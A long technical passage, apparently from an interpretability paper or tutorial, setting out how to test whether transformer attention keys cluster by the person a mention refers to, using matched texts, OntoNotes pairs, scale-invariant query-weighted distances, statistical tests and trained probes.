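The text that introduces the names in one order and the jobs in the other partly solves the problem. Anna's job comes first, but her name comes second. If the key of the later "pilot" reflected only the rank of its clause, it would move towards "Ruth", the first name, but if it reflected the referent, it would move towards "Anna". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same principle in their patching experiments, choosing pairs of texts for which each rival mechanism would produce a different answer.

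However, Anna is still the second person introduced, and "pilot" could take that rank from her name. No single text can exclude this, because each person in a text has her own rank. Comparing two texts can. Take version 1 together with "Clara is the pilot and Emma is the surgeon. The pilot arrived." Let p and p′ be the keys of the later "pilot" in the texts about Ruth and Clara, and compute

[s(Ruth, p) + s(Clara, p′)] − [s(Clara, p) + s(Ruth, p′)].

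Ruth and Clara are both pilots, and each is the first person mentioned in her text, at the same position. If the later "pilot" encodes only its word, position and rank, p and p′ are identical and the result is exactly zero. A positive result means each "pilot" is closer to the woman in its own text. Comparing keys from different texts is normally risky, but here each key appears in one added term and one subtracted term, so a key's general similarity to other keys cancels out.

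A positive result could still mean only that the model copied the word "Ruth" into the later "pilot". The text with two Ruths tests for this, because a head that copied only the name would produce the same key for "pilot" in both versions, and the contrast would be zero.

The two Ruths differ in rank, though, so order could again explain the results in this condition. A head whose keys combined a name with a rank would pass every test in the table. But in such a short text, little else distinguishes the two people, so it would be reasonable to say that this head represents the referent.

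### Why some pronoun texts cannot work

This pair looks like an ideal test of pronouns:

- "Anna hired Ruth because she needed work."
- "Anna hired Ruth because she needed help."

"She" is Ruth in the first sentence and Anna in the second, and only the last word changes. In a model with a causal mask, this test fails for the same reason as the earlier sentences about the chicken. The deciding word comes after "Anna", "Ruth" and "she", so each of those words has the same key in both sentences. The contrast is therefore exactly zero in every head, even if the model later understands both sentences correctly.

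This limits the use of some well-known test texts. Webster and colleagues describe a Winograd schema as a pair of short texts with an ambiguous pronoun and one word that switches its referent. In their example, a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too big (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). In schemas of this form, the deciding word comes after the pronoun, so a causal model gives the pronoun identical keys in both texts and comparing them is uninformative. Researchers have written hundreds of such texts, and anyone who runs them could easily mistake the zero difference for evidence against the hypothesis.

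The remedy is to put the deciding information first:

- "Ruth was poor and Anna was rich. To earn money, she took a second job."
- "Ruth was rich and Anna was poor. To earn money, she took a second job."

The text before "she" states who is poor and that someone wants to earn money. The pronoun's key can therefore reflect the likely referent, although the text doesn't strictly rule out the other woman.

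The sentences about "himself" and "him" that Lepori and McCoy used for BERT also settle the reference by the end of the pronoun. But they do this by changing the pronoun, so the tested mention's wording changes with its referent. Giving the model the whole text twice, as Sakata and colleagues did, would let it use "work" or "help" from the first copy when it processes "she" in the second. This could make the sentences about hiring usable, but it wouldn't show what happens when a model reads a text once.

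### Which token represents a mention

For "The pilot", researchers should again use the key of the last token, "pilot". Invented texts are easiest to build with single-token names and jobs, as Dang and colleagues did with their entities. If "surgeon" took two tokens and "pilot" one, swapping the jobs would move the second "Anna" and change the spacing between the two occurrences of "pilot". Models split words differently, so researchers must check the word list for each model.

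Mentions in natural text are often longer. OntoNotes treats "Richard Godown, president of the Industrial Biotechnology Association" as one mention. Its last token is "Association", whose key starts from the embedding of a word that carries little information about Godown. Clark and colleagues used the main word of each mention instead. In a model with a causal mask, though, the main word's key can't reflect the words after it. The simplest solution is to keep only mentions that end in their main word, such as "the tired pilot".

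Averaging the keys of a mention's tokens is less suitable, because the head never matches a query against that average. Attention weights can be added across tokens, since their sum is the total attention to the word. Clark and colleagues did this for the words that BERT split into pieces, about 8% of the words in their data.

### Checking that the model resolves the reference

If a model doesn't work out who the pilot is, we shouldn't expect its keys to cluster by referent. So the first step is to test whether the model can answer a question about each text.

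The question has to depend on the later mention. "Who is the pilot?" is unsuitable because the first sentence answers it. A better test appends "The name of the person who arrived is" to the text and compares the probabilities of "Ruth" and "Anna". To answer correctly, the model must connect the arrival to the pilot and the pilot to Ruth. The added prompt comes after the text, so the causal mask prevents it from changing the keys being compared.

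An item should pass only if the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always answers "Ruth" gets half of the texts right but passes no items. A model that guesses at random passes a quarter of the items. Asking the question in several ways also helps, because Dang and colleagues report from earlier work that models' answers about what a pronoun refers to depend strongly on the prompt.

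Texts where the model names the wrong person are still useful. If the contrast is just as large in them, the keys seem to follow something other than the referent the model assigns, such as the order of the clauses. If the contrast disappears or changes sign, this supports the view that the keys reflect the assigned referent.

A model that passes the check may link the later "pilot" to Ruth only when it answers, as Oh and Demberg's experiments with boxes suggest, so passing doesn't guarantee that the word already contains information about her. If a model passes nearly all the items but shows no contrast in any head, it probably makes the link later or stores it somewhere other than in the distances between keys.

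### Matched pairs in natural text

Invented texts are short and repetitive, so a result from them may not hold for ordinary writing. Researchers can check this with the English part of OntoNotes, where people have marked which mentions corefer in roughly a million words of news, magazines, web pages and conversations, plus 200,000 words from the New Testament.

The aim is to compare pairs of mentions that corefer with pairs that have the same words and the same distance between them but different referents. Names rarely provide such comparisons, because if "Ruth" occurs twice in a news report, it almost always refers to the same woman. But a pronoun can refer to whoever is under discussion, so two occurrences of "she" can corefer in one passage and not in another.

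Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, compared pairs of the same pronoun, such as "she" and "she", from OntoNotes documents. Some pairs referred to the same entity and others to different entities. They grouped the pairs by distance in steps of 20 tokens. In a left-to-right transformer, the hidden states of coreferring pairs were more similar than those of other pairs at comparable distances.

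Without the grouping by distance, they found no difference, because similarity fell so quickly with distance that coreferring pronouns far apart were less similar than unrelated pronouns close together. The study controlled for both wording and distance, but it examined only the last layer's hidden states, so the same comparison still needs to be done on key vectors.

For keys, the procedure could be as follows:

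1. In each document, list all pairs of the same pronoun, and use only pronouns that the annotators linked to an entity.
2. Label each pair as coreferring or not.
3. Match each coreferring pair with a non-coreferring pair from the same document, with the same pronoun and the same distance in tokens. Where possible, match grammatical role too.
4. Discard pairs without a match, and limit the number of pairs per entity so that main characters don't dominate.

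Suppose "she" occurs at tokens 110, 130 and 150, and refers to Ruth the first two times and to Clara the third. The first two pronouns corefer and the last two don't, but both pairs are 20 tokens apart. For keys taken after rotary position embedding, this equal spacing also controls for the effect of the rotation, which changes the similarity of two keys only through the distance between them. The sample should include about as many passages in which the referent changes between the first two pronouns instead, so that the non-coreferring pair doesn't always come later in the text.

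### How many pairs there are, and what still differs

Coreferring pronouns are easy to find at short distances. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) reports how many mentions separate a mention from its nearest antecedent:

| Type of mention | Median | 90% of antecedents within |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 5 |
| Proper name | 5 | 42 |
| Common noun | 6 | 59 |

Identical pronouns with different referents are harder to find close together, because writers tend to avoid the ambiguity. In Sorodoc and colleagues' test set of 45,665 pronouns, 74.1% had another pronoun with a different referent within the preceding 60 tokens, but only 10.3% had one that was also the same word. That still leaves about 4,700 pronouns, including some that don't mark gender, such as "I" and "you". Among the gendered ones, "he" will probably supply more pairs than "she", because fewer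 than a quarter of the gendered pronouns in the OntoNotes test set are feminine, according to Webster and colleagues.

Sorodoc and colleagues observed that nearby pronouns with the same form or gender but different referents occur mostly in reported speech, as in "I told my driver," he said, "that he …". If the non-coreferring pairs often cross a quotation mark and the coreferring pairs don't, a difference between their keys could reflect quotation instead of reference. The two sets of pairs should therefore also match in how often they cross a quotation mark.

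Context is harder to match. Sentences about one person tend to continue the same theme, and Sorodoc and colleagues suggest that this is how language models learn to distinguish entities. If Ruth is flying a plane and Clara is operating on a patient, both mentions of Ruth as "she" will be surrounded by words about flying. Their keys could be similar because of those words, even if the head doesn't encode who "she" is. The invented texts control for this much better because both versions contain the same words.

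Pairs of pronouns also can't show whether the keys for "Ruth" and "she" cluster. One way to study this in natural text is to replace a repeated name with a pronoun and compare the two versions, but the replacement can make it unclear who the pronoun refers to. Kajikawa and colleagues used such replacements to hide the links between mentions. In their experiment, GPT-2's predictions normally explained people's reading times for each word better when the model had a long context, and the replacements reduced this advantage by 20 to 40%. If the keys become less similar after a replacement, the cause could be the loss of shared wording or the loss of a clear referent. The edited texts therefore need the same comprehension check as the invented ones.

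### What annotation rules and errors do

OntoNotes doesn't link general mentions to each other, so some mentions have different labels even though they refer to much the same thing. In a passage about what parents should do, Pradhan and colleagues show three uses of "parents" that each form a separate entity with their own "they". A test that used these as non-coreferring pairs would wrongly treat mentions of parents in general as having different referents. Restricting the test to "he" and "she" avoids most such cases. A missing label is also not evidence of a different referent, because OntoNotes marks only mentions that corefer with something else in the document.

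Annotators also make mistakes. On the English texts, agreement between two annotators ranged from 78.4 for magazines to 89.4 for the New Testament, where 100 is perfect. Pradhan and colleagues examined 15,000 disagreements and attributed 26% of them to annotator error and 25% to genuine ambiguity. A third person settled the disagreements, which usually caught the errors.

Random errors make a real effect look smaller. Let C be the average similarity of truly coreferring pairs and N that of the others. If a share e of the pairs labelled coreferring are wrong, and a share f of the pairs labelled non-coreferring are wrong, the measured difference is

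[(1 − e)C + eN] − [(1 − f)N + fC] = (1 − e − f)(C − N).

With 5% errors in each group, the measured difference would be 90% of the true one. Random errors alone can't create a difference where none exists.

Labelling errors that follow wording or distance are more dangerous. Coreference software of the kind Pradhan and colleagues describe relies mainly on surface clues such as matching words and nearness. If it labelled the pairs, it would more often wrongly mark two mentions as coreferring when they were close together or had similar contexts. Those pairs would probably have similar keys anyway, so the test could find a difference even in a head that doesn't encode referents. Human labels are therefore much safer, and a researcher can check a sample of the matched pairs by hand before measuring any keys.

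## Measuring distance between keys and testing the difference

Matched texts provide the pairs of mentions to compare, but the test also needs a measure of how far apart two keys are. The usual measures, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, can both change even when what the model computes stays the same.

### Different keys, same attention

Suppose we multiply the first entry of every key in a head by 10 and divide the first entry of every query by 10. In the model's weights, this means multiplying one column of W_K by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_Q by 10. The first entry still contributes (q₁/10) × (10k₁) = q₁k₁ to each dot product, so every attention score stays the same. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which had a cosine similarity of 0, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 99/101, about 0.98.

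This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the first entry of each key encodes the referent and the second encodes whether the word is a name or a pronoun. "Ruth" has the key (1, 1), "she" (referring to Ruth) has (1, −1), and "Clara" has (−1, 1).

| Version of the head | Cosine, "Ruth" and "she" | Cosine, "Ruth" and "Clara" | Distance, "Ruth" and "she" | Distance, "Ruth" and "Clara" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
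| Original | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First key entry × 10 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 2 | 20 |
| Second key entry × 10 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 20 | 2 |

All three versions produce the same attention weights when the queries are adjusted to match. But mentions seem to cluster by referent in the second version, by word type in the third, and by neither in the original.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that cosines, lengths and distances in key space describe a particular set of weights, not the function the model computes. One of their examples is KeyDiff, which shrinks the KV cache by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but it could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. The problem also occurs outside attention. *Is Cosine-Similarity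 of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when their dot products are fixed.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces only one set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about the model we have, but they say that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. A factor of 10 is unlikely in practice, because training usually penalises large weights, and if the product of two columns' lengths is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when the lengths are equal. This penalty discourages extreme imbalances, but it doesn't make the geometry of the keys match what the queries use.

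### What rotation and normalisation rule out

Rotary position embedding reduces the number of changes that leave the attention scores the same. It rotates the entries of a key in pairs, so scaling one entry of a pair without the other would change the scores. Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues (2026) report in *WUSH-KV* that the only changes that commute with the rotation are those that scale or turn a whole pair. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that this condition fully describes the remaining freedom in the queries and keys of rotary attention.

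The example in the table still works if each of its two entries stands for a whole pair. The scale factors can differ between pairs, so neither cosine nor length is fixed.

Grouped-query attention adds another restriction, because query heads that share a key head must all use the same rescaling (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts how many numbers remain free in each layer. With H query heads, G key heads and D entries per key, there are H × D² without either restriction and G × D with both. For Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 128 entries per key, the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024. Half of the 1,024 are scale factors, one for each pair in each key head, and they are enough to change the cosines.

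Normalisation may not fully solve the problem. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the arbitrariness disappears when training constrains all vectors to length 1. Models such as Qwen3 rescale each key to a standard length, but then multiply each entry by a learned number called a gain. Chen and colleagues find that if the gains are fixed, the only change left is to flip the sign of a whole pair, which doesn't affect cosines. They add that more changes may be possible if the gains can vary.

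For example, multiplying the key gains of one pair by 10 and dividing that pair's query gains by 10 leaves the scores the same but changes the cosines between the final keys. Cosines taken after the rescaling but before the gains should not be affected, though attention doesn't compare queries with keys at that stage.

### A distance built from scores

Attention depends on keys only through scores, so a distance built from scores can't be affected by changes that leave them alone. If we replaced key k_a with key k_b, the score from a query q would change by q · δ, where δ = k_a − k_b. The query-weighted distance is the typical size of this change over the queries that the head actually computes:

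1. Collect N of the head's queries, q_1 to q_N.
2. Square the change in score for each one and take the average: D² = (1/N) Σ_n (q_n · δ)².
3. Expand the square. For a single query, (q · δ)² is the sum of q_i q_j δ_i δ_j over all pairs of entries i and j.
4. Only the q's vary from query to query, so average the products q_i q_j and put the results in a matrix Ω. This gives D² = δ Ω δᵀ.

The matrix Ω is the second-moment matrix of the queries. It gives more weight to differences between keys in directions where the queries tend to have large components. Yao and colleagues derive this distance as a replacement for the cosine in KeyDiff.

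Suppose the head in the table has two queries, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Over these queries, q₁² averages 9, q₂² averages 1, and q₁q₂ averages 0. The keys for "Ruth" and "she" differ by (0, 2), so D² = 1 × 2² = 4 and D = 2. The keys for "Ruth" and "Clara" differ by (2, 0), so D² = 9 × 2² = 36 and D = 6.

When the first key entry is ten times as large, the queries become (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), and the average of q₁² falls to 0.09. "Ruth" and "Clara" now differ by (20, 0), so D² = 0.09 × 400 = 36, as before. The distances are 2 and 6 in all three versions of the head, so this head groups the mentions by referent, at least when distance is measured using its queries.

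If queries are equally strong in every direction and their entries are unrelated, D is a multiple of Euclidean distance. For a real head, it also helps to divide D by √d_k, as the head does with dot products. A value of 1 then means swapping one key for the other typically changes a score by 1, which changes the ratio of attention weights by a factor of about 2.7.

Ω also gives a version of cosine similarity that survives rescaling:

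k_a Ω k_bᵀ / √((k_a Ω k_aᵀ)(k_b Ω k_bᵀ)).

This measures whether the two keys get similar patterns of scores from the queries, ignoring their overall size. In the example, it is 0.8 for "Ruth" and "she" and −0.8 for "Ruth" and "Clara", whichever version of the head we use.

### Does the weighting matter in practice?

Research on compressing the KV cache suggests that the queries affect how much an error in the keys matters. *OSCAR* (Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total squared error in the scores equals, up to a constant, the error in the keys weighted by the same kind of query matrix, so errors in heavily queried directions change the scores much more. *Dual-QK* (2026) similarly finds that one entry of the keys can have a modest error but contribute a lot to the error in the scores, because the queries are large in that entry.

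Chen and colleagues tested a transformation based on both query and key statistics, with a corresponding one for values. They stored most of Qwen3-8B's cache with 2 bits per number and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 9.72 for the uncompressed model, 10.51 with their transformation and 14.22 with a random rotation. The two methods differ in more than their use of queries, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to query weighting.

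A plain average over queries includes changes in scores so low that the softmax reduces them to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that takes the attention weights into account, but it reduced the error in the attention layers' output only from 0.208 to 0.195. The plain average therefore seems a reasonable starting point, though a measure that works for compression may not detect a small effect of reference.

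### Choosing the queries

The test items themselves contain too few useful queries. Under the causal mask, only the later mention and the tokens after it can attend to both mentions. In a text that ends with "The pilot arrived.", those tokens are "pilot", "arrived" and the full stop. The queries from these tokens could also differ between the two versions of an item, which would change the measured distance even if the keys stayed the same.

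It is better to estimate Ω once, from a separate collection of ordinary text, and use it for every item. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues used 8,878 tokens for calibration, and Chen and colleagues used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each in one experiment. For keys with 128 entries, Ω contains 8,256 distinct numbers. An estimate from fewer than 128 queries would give some directions zero weight only because there was too little data.

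Using ordinary text also has a disadvantage, because a head might attend to mentions of a particular person only occasionally, for example just before a pronoun. The average would then give little weight to the directions the head uses for this. A second estimate of Ω, based only on queries from such places, would show whether the result depends on which queries are used.

When several query heads share a key head, Chen and colleagues add up the query heads' statistics. This gives one distance per key space, but it can hide a query head that treats the mentions differently from the other heads. Researchers can also report the distance for each query head.

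### Centring the keys

Key space has another kind of freedom. If we add the same vector b to every key as used in the dot product, each score for a query q increases by q · b. Softmax is unaffected, because it divides each exponential by their sum and the common factor cancels:

e^(s_j + c) / Σ_m e^(s_m + c) = e^(s_j) / Σ_m e^(s_m).

Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 7 and 5. A lemma in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) states the converse, that two lists of scores give the same weights only if they differ by a constant.

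The part that all keys share therefore doesn't affect which token the head attends to, but it can dominate the cosine. *SageAttention* (2024), a method for speeding up attention, uses the observation that each key is a large vector shared by all tokens plus a small token-specific part. For the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the earlier example, subtracting the shared vector (10, 0) changes the cosine from 0.98 to −1.

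SageAttention subtracts the average key for this reason. The follow-up paper *SageBwd* (2026) explains that subtracting it from the keys alone requires no later correction. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) tested the same principle in BART and the large version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Changing the constant vector added to all keys left the final hidden states the same to within about 0.00001, but changing the corresponding vector for queries or values had large effects.

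Neither of those models uses rotary position embedding. In a model that does, a vector added to all keys before rotation turns by a different angle at each position, so it no longer shifts all keys equally. The argument therefore justifies centring keys only after rotation. Centring them before rotation can make cosines easier to interpret, but it may remove something that affects attention.

Euclidean and query-weighted distances need no centring because they depend only on the difference between two keys, which cancels any shared vector. For cosine, the average key that is subtracted should come from a fixed set of texts and exclude attention sinks. The choice of average can matter a lot. *ManifoldKV* (Datta, Neeraj and colleagues, 2026) compressed the cache by keeping the keys furthest from the average. On 64,000-token texts, accuracy was 35.2% with one average for the whole text and 84.3%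 with a separate average for each stretch of the text.

### What each measure answers

Rotation alone can make identical keys look different, so researchers also have to choose between keys from before and after it. If only cached keys are available, they can undo the rotation with little compute. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* so that one linear map can predict values from keys at all positions.

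The query-weighted distance needs more care because an attention score depends on how far the query is from the key. We can remove the effect of the mentions' different positions by rotating both keys to the same position and averaging over queries at a realistic range of distances from that position.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Centred cosine, before rotation | Do the two keys point in similar directions, regardless of position and length? |
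| Euclidean, before rotation | How different are the keys in direction and length, regardless of position? |
| Centred cosine, after rotation | Do the keys point in similar directions at their actual positions? |
| Euclidean, after rotation | How far apart could any query of a given length score the two mentions? |
| Query-weighted, same position | How differently would the head's queries score the mentions because of their content? |
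| Query-weighted, after rotation | How differently do the head's queries score the mentions where they are? |

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the keys, which can reduce accuracy. In a task with three hidden items and half of the cache removed, the Euclidean method of Datta and colleagues scored 92.4%, while KeyDiff, which uses cosine similarity, scored 77.0%. This suggests that length carries useful information, although most of the researchers work for the company that developed the method. However, a few large entries can dominate Euclidean distance. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, for instance, Chen and colleagues found spikes concentrated in essentially one entry of the keys.

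The query-weighted distance at a common position is the best main measure for testing the hypothesis, since it isolates content and doesn't depend on arbitrary scaling. However, keys that are close by this measure can be far apart in ordinary distance. The keys (1, 0) and (1, 5) in the earlier example are 5 apart, but their query-weighted distance is zero if all queries are like (3, 0). A small value means that the two mentions get similar scores from the head's queries, which might be because the property that separates them doesn't affect those scores. The ordinary distances are therefore still worth reporting, and a result is more convincing if it appears in every measure than in only one.

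### Margins and ranking scores

The margin is the similarity of a same-referent pair minus the similarity of its control pair. For a distance, the order is reversed so that a positive margin always supports the hypothesis. For the swapped texts about Ruth and Anna, the margin is the average of the two contrasts defined with those texts.

Each control needs its own margin. If a head's average margin is 0.30 over pairs with different words and −0.02 over lexical controls, an overall average of 0.14 would look like success even though the head fails the more important comparison.

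The AUC, the ranking score from the tests that matched records by their keys, complements the margin. Here it is the share of all comparisons in which a same-referent pair is more similar than a control pair. Ties count as half, and 0.5 means no difference. Unlike purity, the AUC doesn't require assigning mentions to clusters.

These similarities are invented:

| Text | Same referent | Lexical control | Unmatched pair |
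|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The margins over the lexical control are 0.04, 0.05, 0.13 and −0.02, and average 0.05. The AUC is the fraction of the 16 pairs of same-referent and control values in which the same-referent value is higher. The value 0.62 is higher than all four controls, 0.55 is higher than three, 0.48 is higher than two, and 0.31 is higher than none, so the AUC is 9/16, or 0.56.

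Against the unmatched pairs, the average margin is 0.365 and the AUC is 1, but most of the difference comes from wording. Someone who used only unmatched pairs would mistake this for perfect separation of referents by the head.

The same-referent pair is more similar than its control in 3 out of 4 texts, but the AUC is only 0.56 because it also compares pairs across texts, and similarities are generally higher in some texts than in others. For matched items, the share of texts with a positive margin is therefore the better ranking score. Both scores depend only on order, so they are easy to compare across heads whose similarities have different ranges. But they don't show how large a difference is, and even a tiny positive margin in every text would give a share of 1.

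### Treating each text as one observation

A text with 10 mentions has 45 pairs of mentions, and each mention belongs to 9 of them. If the key for one mention of "Ruth" is unusual because it is near the start of the text, all 9 distances from it shift together. Standard formulas that treat pairs as independent would then make the result look much more certain than it is.

For example, 200 such texts contain 9,000 pairs. If similarities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.2/√9,000 ≈ 0.002. If the pairs within each text were perfectly correlated, the correct standard error would be 0.2/√200 ≈ 0.014, nearly seven times as large. The true value is probably between the two.

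With the bootstrap, the researcher doesn't have to work out how pairs depend on each other. The researcher draws 200 texts at random with replacement from the original 200, keeping all the pairs in each text together, and computes the average margin. This is repeated several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval. If many texts use the same names, the researcher should draw whole groups of texts that share names, since a peculiarity in the key of "Ruth" would affect every text that uses the name.

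A permutation test asks how often a result this large would occur if reference made no difference. In that case, calling one pair the test pair and the other the control would be arbitrary, and swapping the labels reverses the sign of the text's margin. The test works as follows:

1. Average the margins within each text, so that each text contributes one number.
2. Reverse the sign of each text's number at random and compute the overall average.
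3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the real one.

The signs of the four invented margins over the lexical control can form 16 patterns. Only the original pattern and the one with all four margins positive give an average of at least 0.05. The p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125, so four texts like these are weak evidence. The test assumes that if reference has no effect, positive and negative margins of the same size are equally likely. Averaging the contrasts for both women makes this assumption more plausible, because effects that raise one contrast and lower the other cancel out.

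Randomly reassigning the labels of individual pairs would be wrong because the labels constrain each other. If mention A corefers with B and B with C, then A must corefer with C, but random labels could break this rule.

### Regression for the remaining differences

Natural texts never match perfectly, so a regression can help estimate how much each property contributes to similarity:

similarity = β₀ + β₁ × same referent + β₂ × same token + β₃ × distance + β₄ × difference in order index + β₅ × same type + error.

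"Same referent", "same token" and "same type" are 1 if true of the pair and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much more similar the two keys in a pair are when they share a referent and the other properties are equal. Each text should have its own β₀, and uncertainty should again be estimated by resampling whole texts.

Suppose a shared token adds 0.25 to the similarity and a shared referent adds 0.05. If 60% of coreferring pairs and 5% of other pairs share a token, the raw difference between the groups is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.19, almost four times the true effect of reference. A regression that includes token sharing as a predictor can recover the 0.05.

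Distance shouldn't be a linear term, because the effect of rotation isn't linear in distance. Separate terms for ranges of distance, such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 tokens, make fewer assumptions.

Order index causes a more basic problem because each person in a text has her own rank. A term for "same order index" would be identical to one for "same referent", and no amount of data from single texts could separate them. Using the size of the difference in rank helps only if its effect on similarity follows a known pattern. For instance, if similarity falls by 0.02 with each step as the difference grows from 1 to 5, we can extend the line to 0 and attribute any extra similarity there to reference. But if the head only distinguishes "same rank" from "different rank", this method would wrongly attribute that effect to reference. The comparison between the texts about Ruth and Clara handles order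 better because it compares people who have the same rank in different texts.

Regression also adjusts only for the properties in the formula, which has no term for similar surrounding words. The matched texts should therefore provide the main result, and regression can check whether it holds in natural texts.

### Searching 256 key spaces

Llama-3.1 8B has 256 key heads, 8 in each of its 32 layers. If none of them encoded referents, testing each one at p < 0.05 would still produce about 13 false positives on average. The largest estimate among 256 independent heads with no effect would typically be about 2.8 standard errors above zero, so a plot of that head alone would look like strong evidence of an effect.

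The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 256 key spaces, it requires p < 0.0002. The permutation test needs at least 13 texts to reach this level, even if every margin is positive, because its smallest possible p-value for n texts is 1/2ⁿ.

The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when heads behave similarly. Another test picks texts at random, reverses the signs of their differences in all 256 key spaces at once, and records the largest result in standard errors. Repeating this with new random picks gives the range of maxima expected by chance. A head counts as a discovery only if its actual result, also in standard errors, exceeds 95% of these maxima.

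Neither correction gives a fair estimate of the effect in the winning head, which probably won partly by luck. To get one, researchers need to choose the heads on one set of texts and test them on another. The second set should use different names, jobs and sentence templates, so that a head tuned to one template doesn't pass. If researchers test ten heads on the second set, the significance threshold for each is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

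Suppose the true margin is 0.05 and margins vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2. To detect the effect 80% of the time, a researcher would need about 310 texts to test all 256 key spaces, or about 190 to test ten chosen heads. Choosing those heads requires additional, separate texts, so splitting the data doesn't save much work, but it gives an estimate that isn't inflated by the search.

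Using several controls doesn't require a further correction if the claim is that a head passes all of them. If even one control fully explains a head's clustering, that head has at most a 5% chance of passing that control at the 5% level, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. A correction would be necessary if passing any one control counted as success.

### Two checks on the procedure

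Before testing whether keys cluster by referent, researchers should check that their procedure detects an expected effect. Pairs with the same token should have more similar keys than pairs with different tokens the same distance apart in the text, particularly in early layers. In the first layer of a model that adds positional information only by rotation, the keys of two occurrences of "pilot" are identical before rotation. If same-token pairs don't cluster even there, something is probably wrong with the code. For example, it may read the wrong tokens' keys because it doesn't account for a start-of-text token, which shifts every position by one.

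This check uses ordinary distances, because a head's queries may be largely insensitive to the exact word. Keys in some later heads may not cluster by token, which isn't a problem if keys in the early layers do.

The other check is that the margin in the first layer must be zero, apart from rounding. First-layer keys contain no information from the surrounding text, so they can't show an effect of reference. In the two versions of the item about Ruth and Anna, the later "pilot" is the same token at the same position, so its first-layer key is the same in both, before and after rotation. A clearly non-zero margin would mean that the positions don't match, or that the code has mislabelled the layers and is reading the second.

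First-layer keys can also be used to check how well pairs from natural text are matched. Coreferring and non-coreferring pairs of "she" at equal distances should have the same average cosine in the first layer. If they don't, one set might contain more sentences that begin with "She", which is a different token. A first-layer difference can come only from wording or position, not from reference, so its size shows how badly the two sets are matched.

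## Trained probes and the controls they need

A head's keys can encode who a mention refers to even if distances between whole keys barely reflect it. Suppose a key has 128 entries and only four encode the referent, each equal to 1 for Ruth and −1 for Clara. The other 124 are independent random numbers with variance 1. The squared distance between two keys then averages 248 if they share a referent and 264 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 31 in both cases. Ranking pairs by distance gives an AUC of only about 0.64, although the four entries alone would separate the two people perfectly.

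Grammatical information can be concentrated in a few entries of a vector. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) examined properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. On average, 35 of the 768 entries in BERT's vectors were enough to recover a reasonable amount of the information about a property, and further entries added little.

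A trained probe can use labelled examples to find such entries, or directions that combine several of them. This makes it more sensitive than a plain distance measure, but also more likely to mislead, because training uses anything that predicts the labels.

### Two ways to probe a pair of keys

One design learns a distance. It multiplies the difference between two keys by a matrix A with r columns and measures the length of the result:

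d² = ‖(k_a − k_b)A‖².

The probe predicts "same referent" if d² is below a threshold, and training adjusts both A and the threshold. Hewitt and Manning used a distance of this form to look for sentence structure. Their probe finds a linear map under which squared distances between words match distances in the parse tree (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021, *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*).

The formula resembles the query-weighted distance, with AAᵀ in place of Ω, but A is learned from labels, while Ω comes from the head's queries. Rescaling the keys doesn't limit what the probe can find. If every key's first entry is multiplied by 10, dividing the first row of A by 10 restores the original distances.

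The other design applies the bilinear probe described earlier to keys. It computes

s = k_a B k_bᵀ + c,

and predicts "same referent" if s is positive. Training adjusts the matrix B and the number c. This probe can detect relations that a learned distance can't. Suppose keys have a single entry:

| Mention | Key |
|---|---|
| "Ruth" | 1 |
| "she" (Ruth) | −1 |
| "Clara" | −1 |
| "she" (Clara) | 1 |

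With B = −1 and c = 0, the score is 1 for each name with its own pronoun and −1 with the other woman's pronoun, so the bilinear probe matches names to pronouns perfectly, even though each name has the same key as the wrong pronoun. The learned distance fails because the correct pairs are 2 apart and the wrong pairs are 0 apart.

If a probe succeeds with a learned distance, coreferring mentions are closer together in some projection of key space, whereas success with a bilinear score means only that some combination of two keys predicts whether their mentions corefer. Neither result shows that the full key vectors cluster.

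Li and colleagues trained a bilinear probe on pairs of image patches, and its best accuracy was 90.2%, on the hidden states of DINOv2-Large. A probe that added up a separate score for each patch did significantly worse, and so did one that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments.

Most pairs of patches came from different objects, so always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. A probe of key vectors should therefore use equal numbers of coreferring and non-coreferring pairs. In a starker example from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, a probe for Latin was right slightly more than 65% of the time, about the same as always choosing the most common answer.

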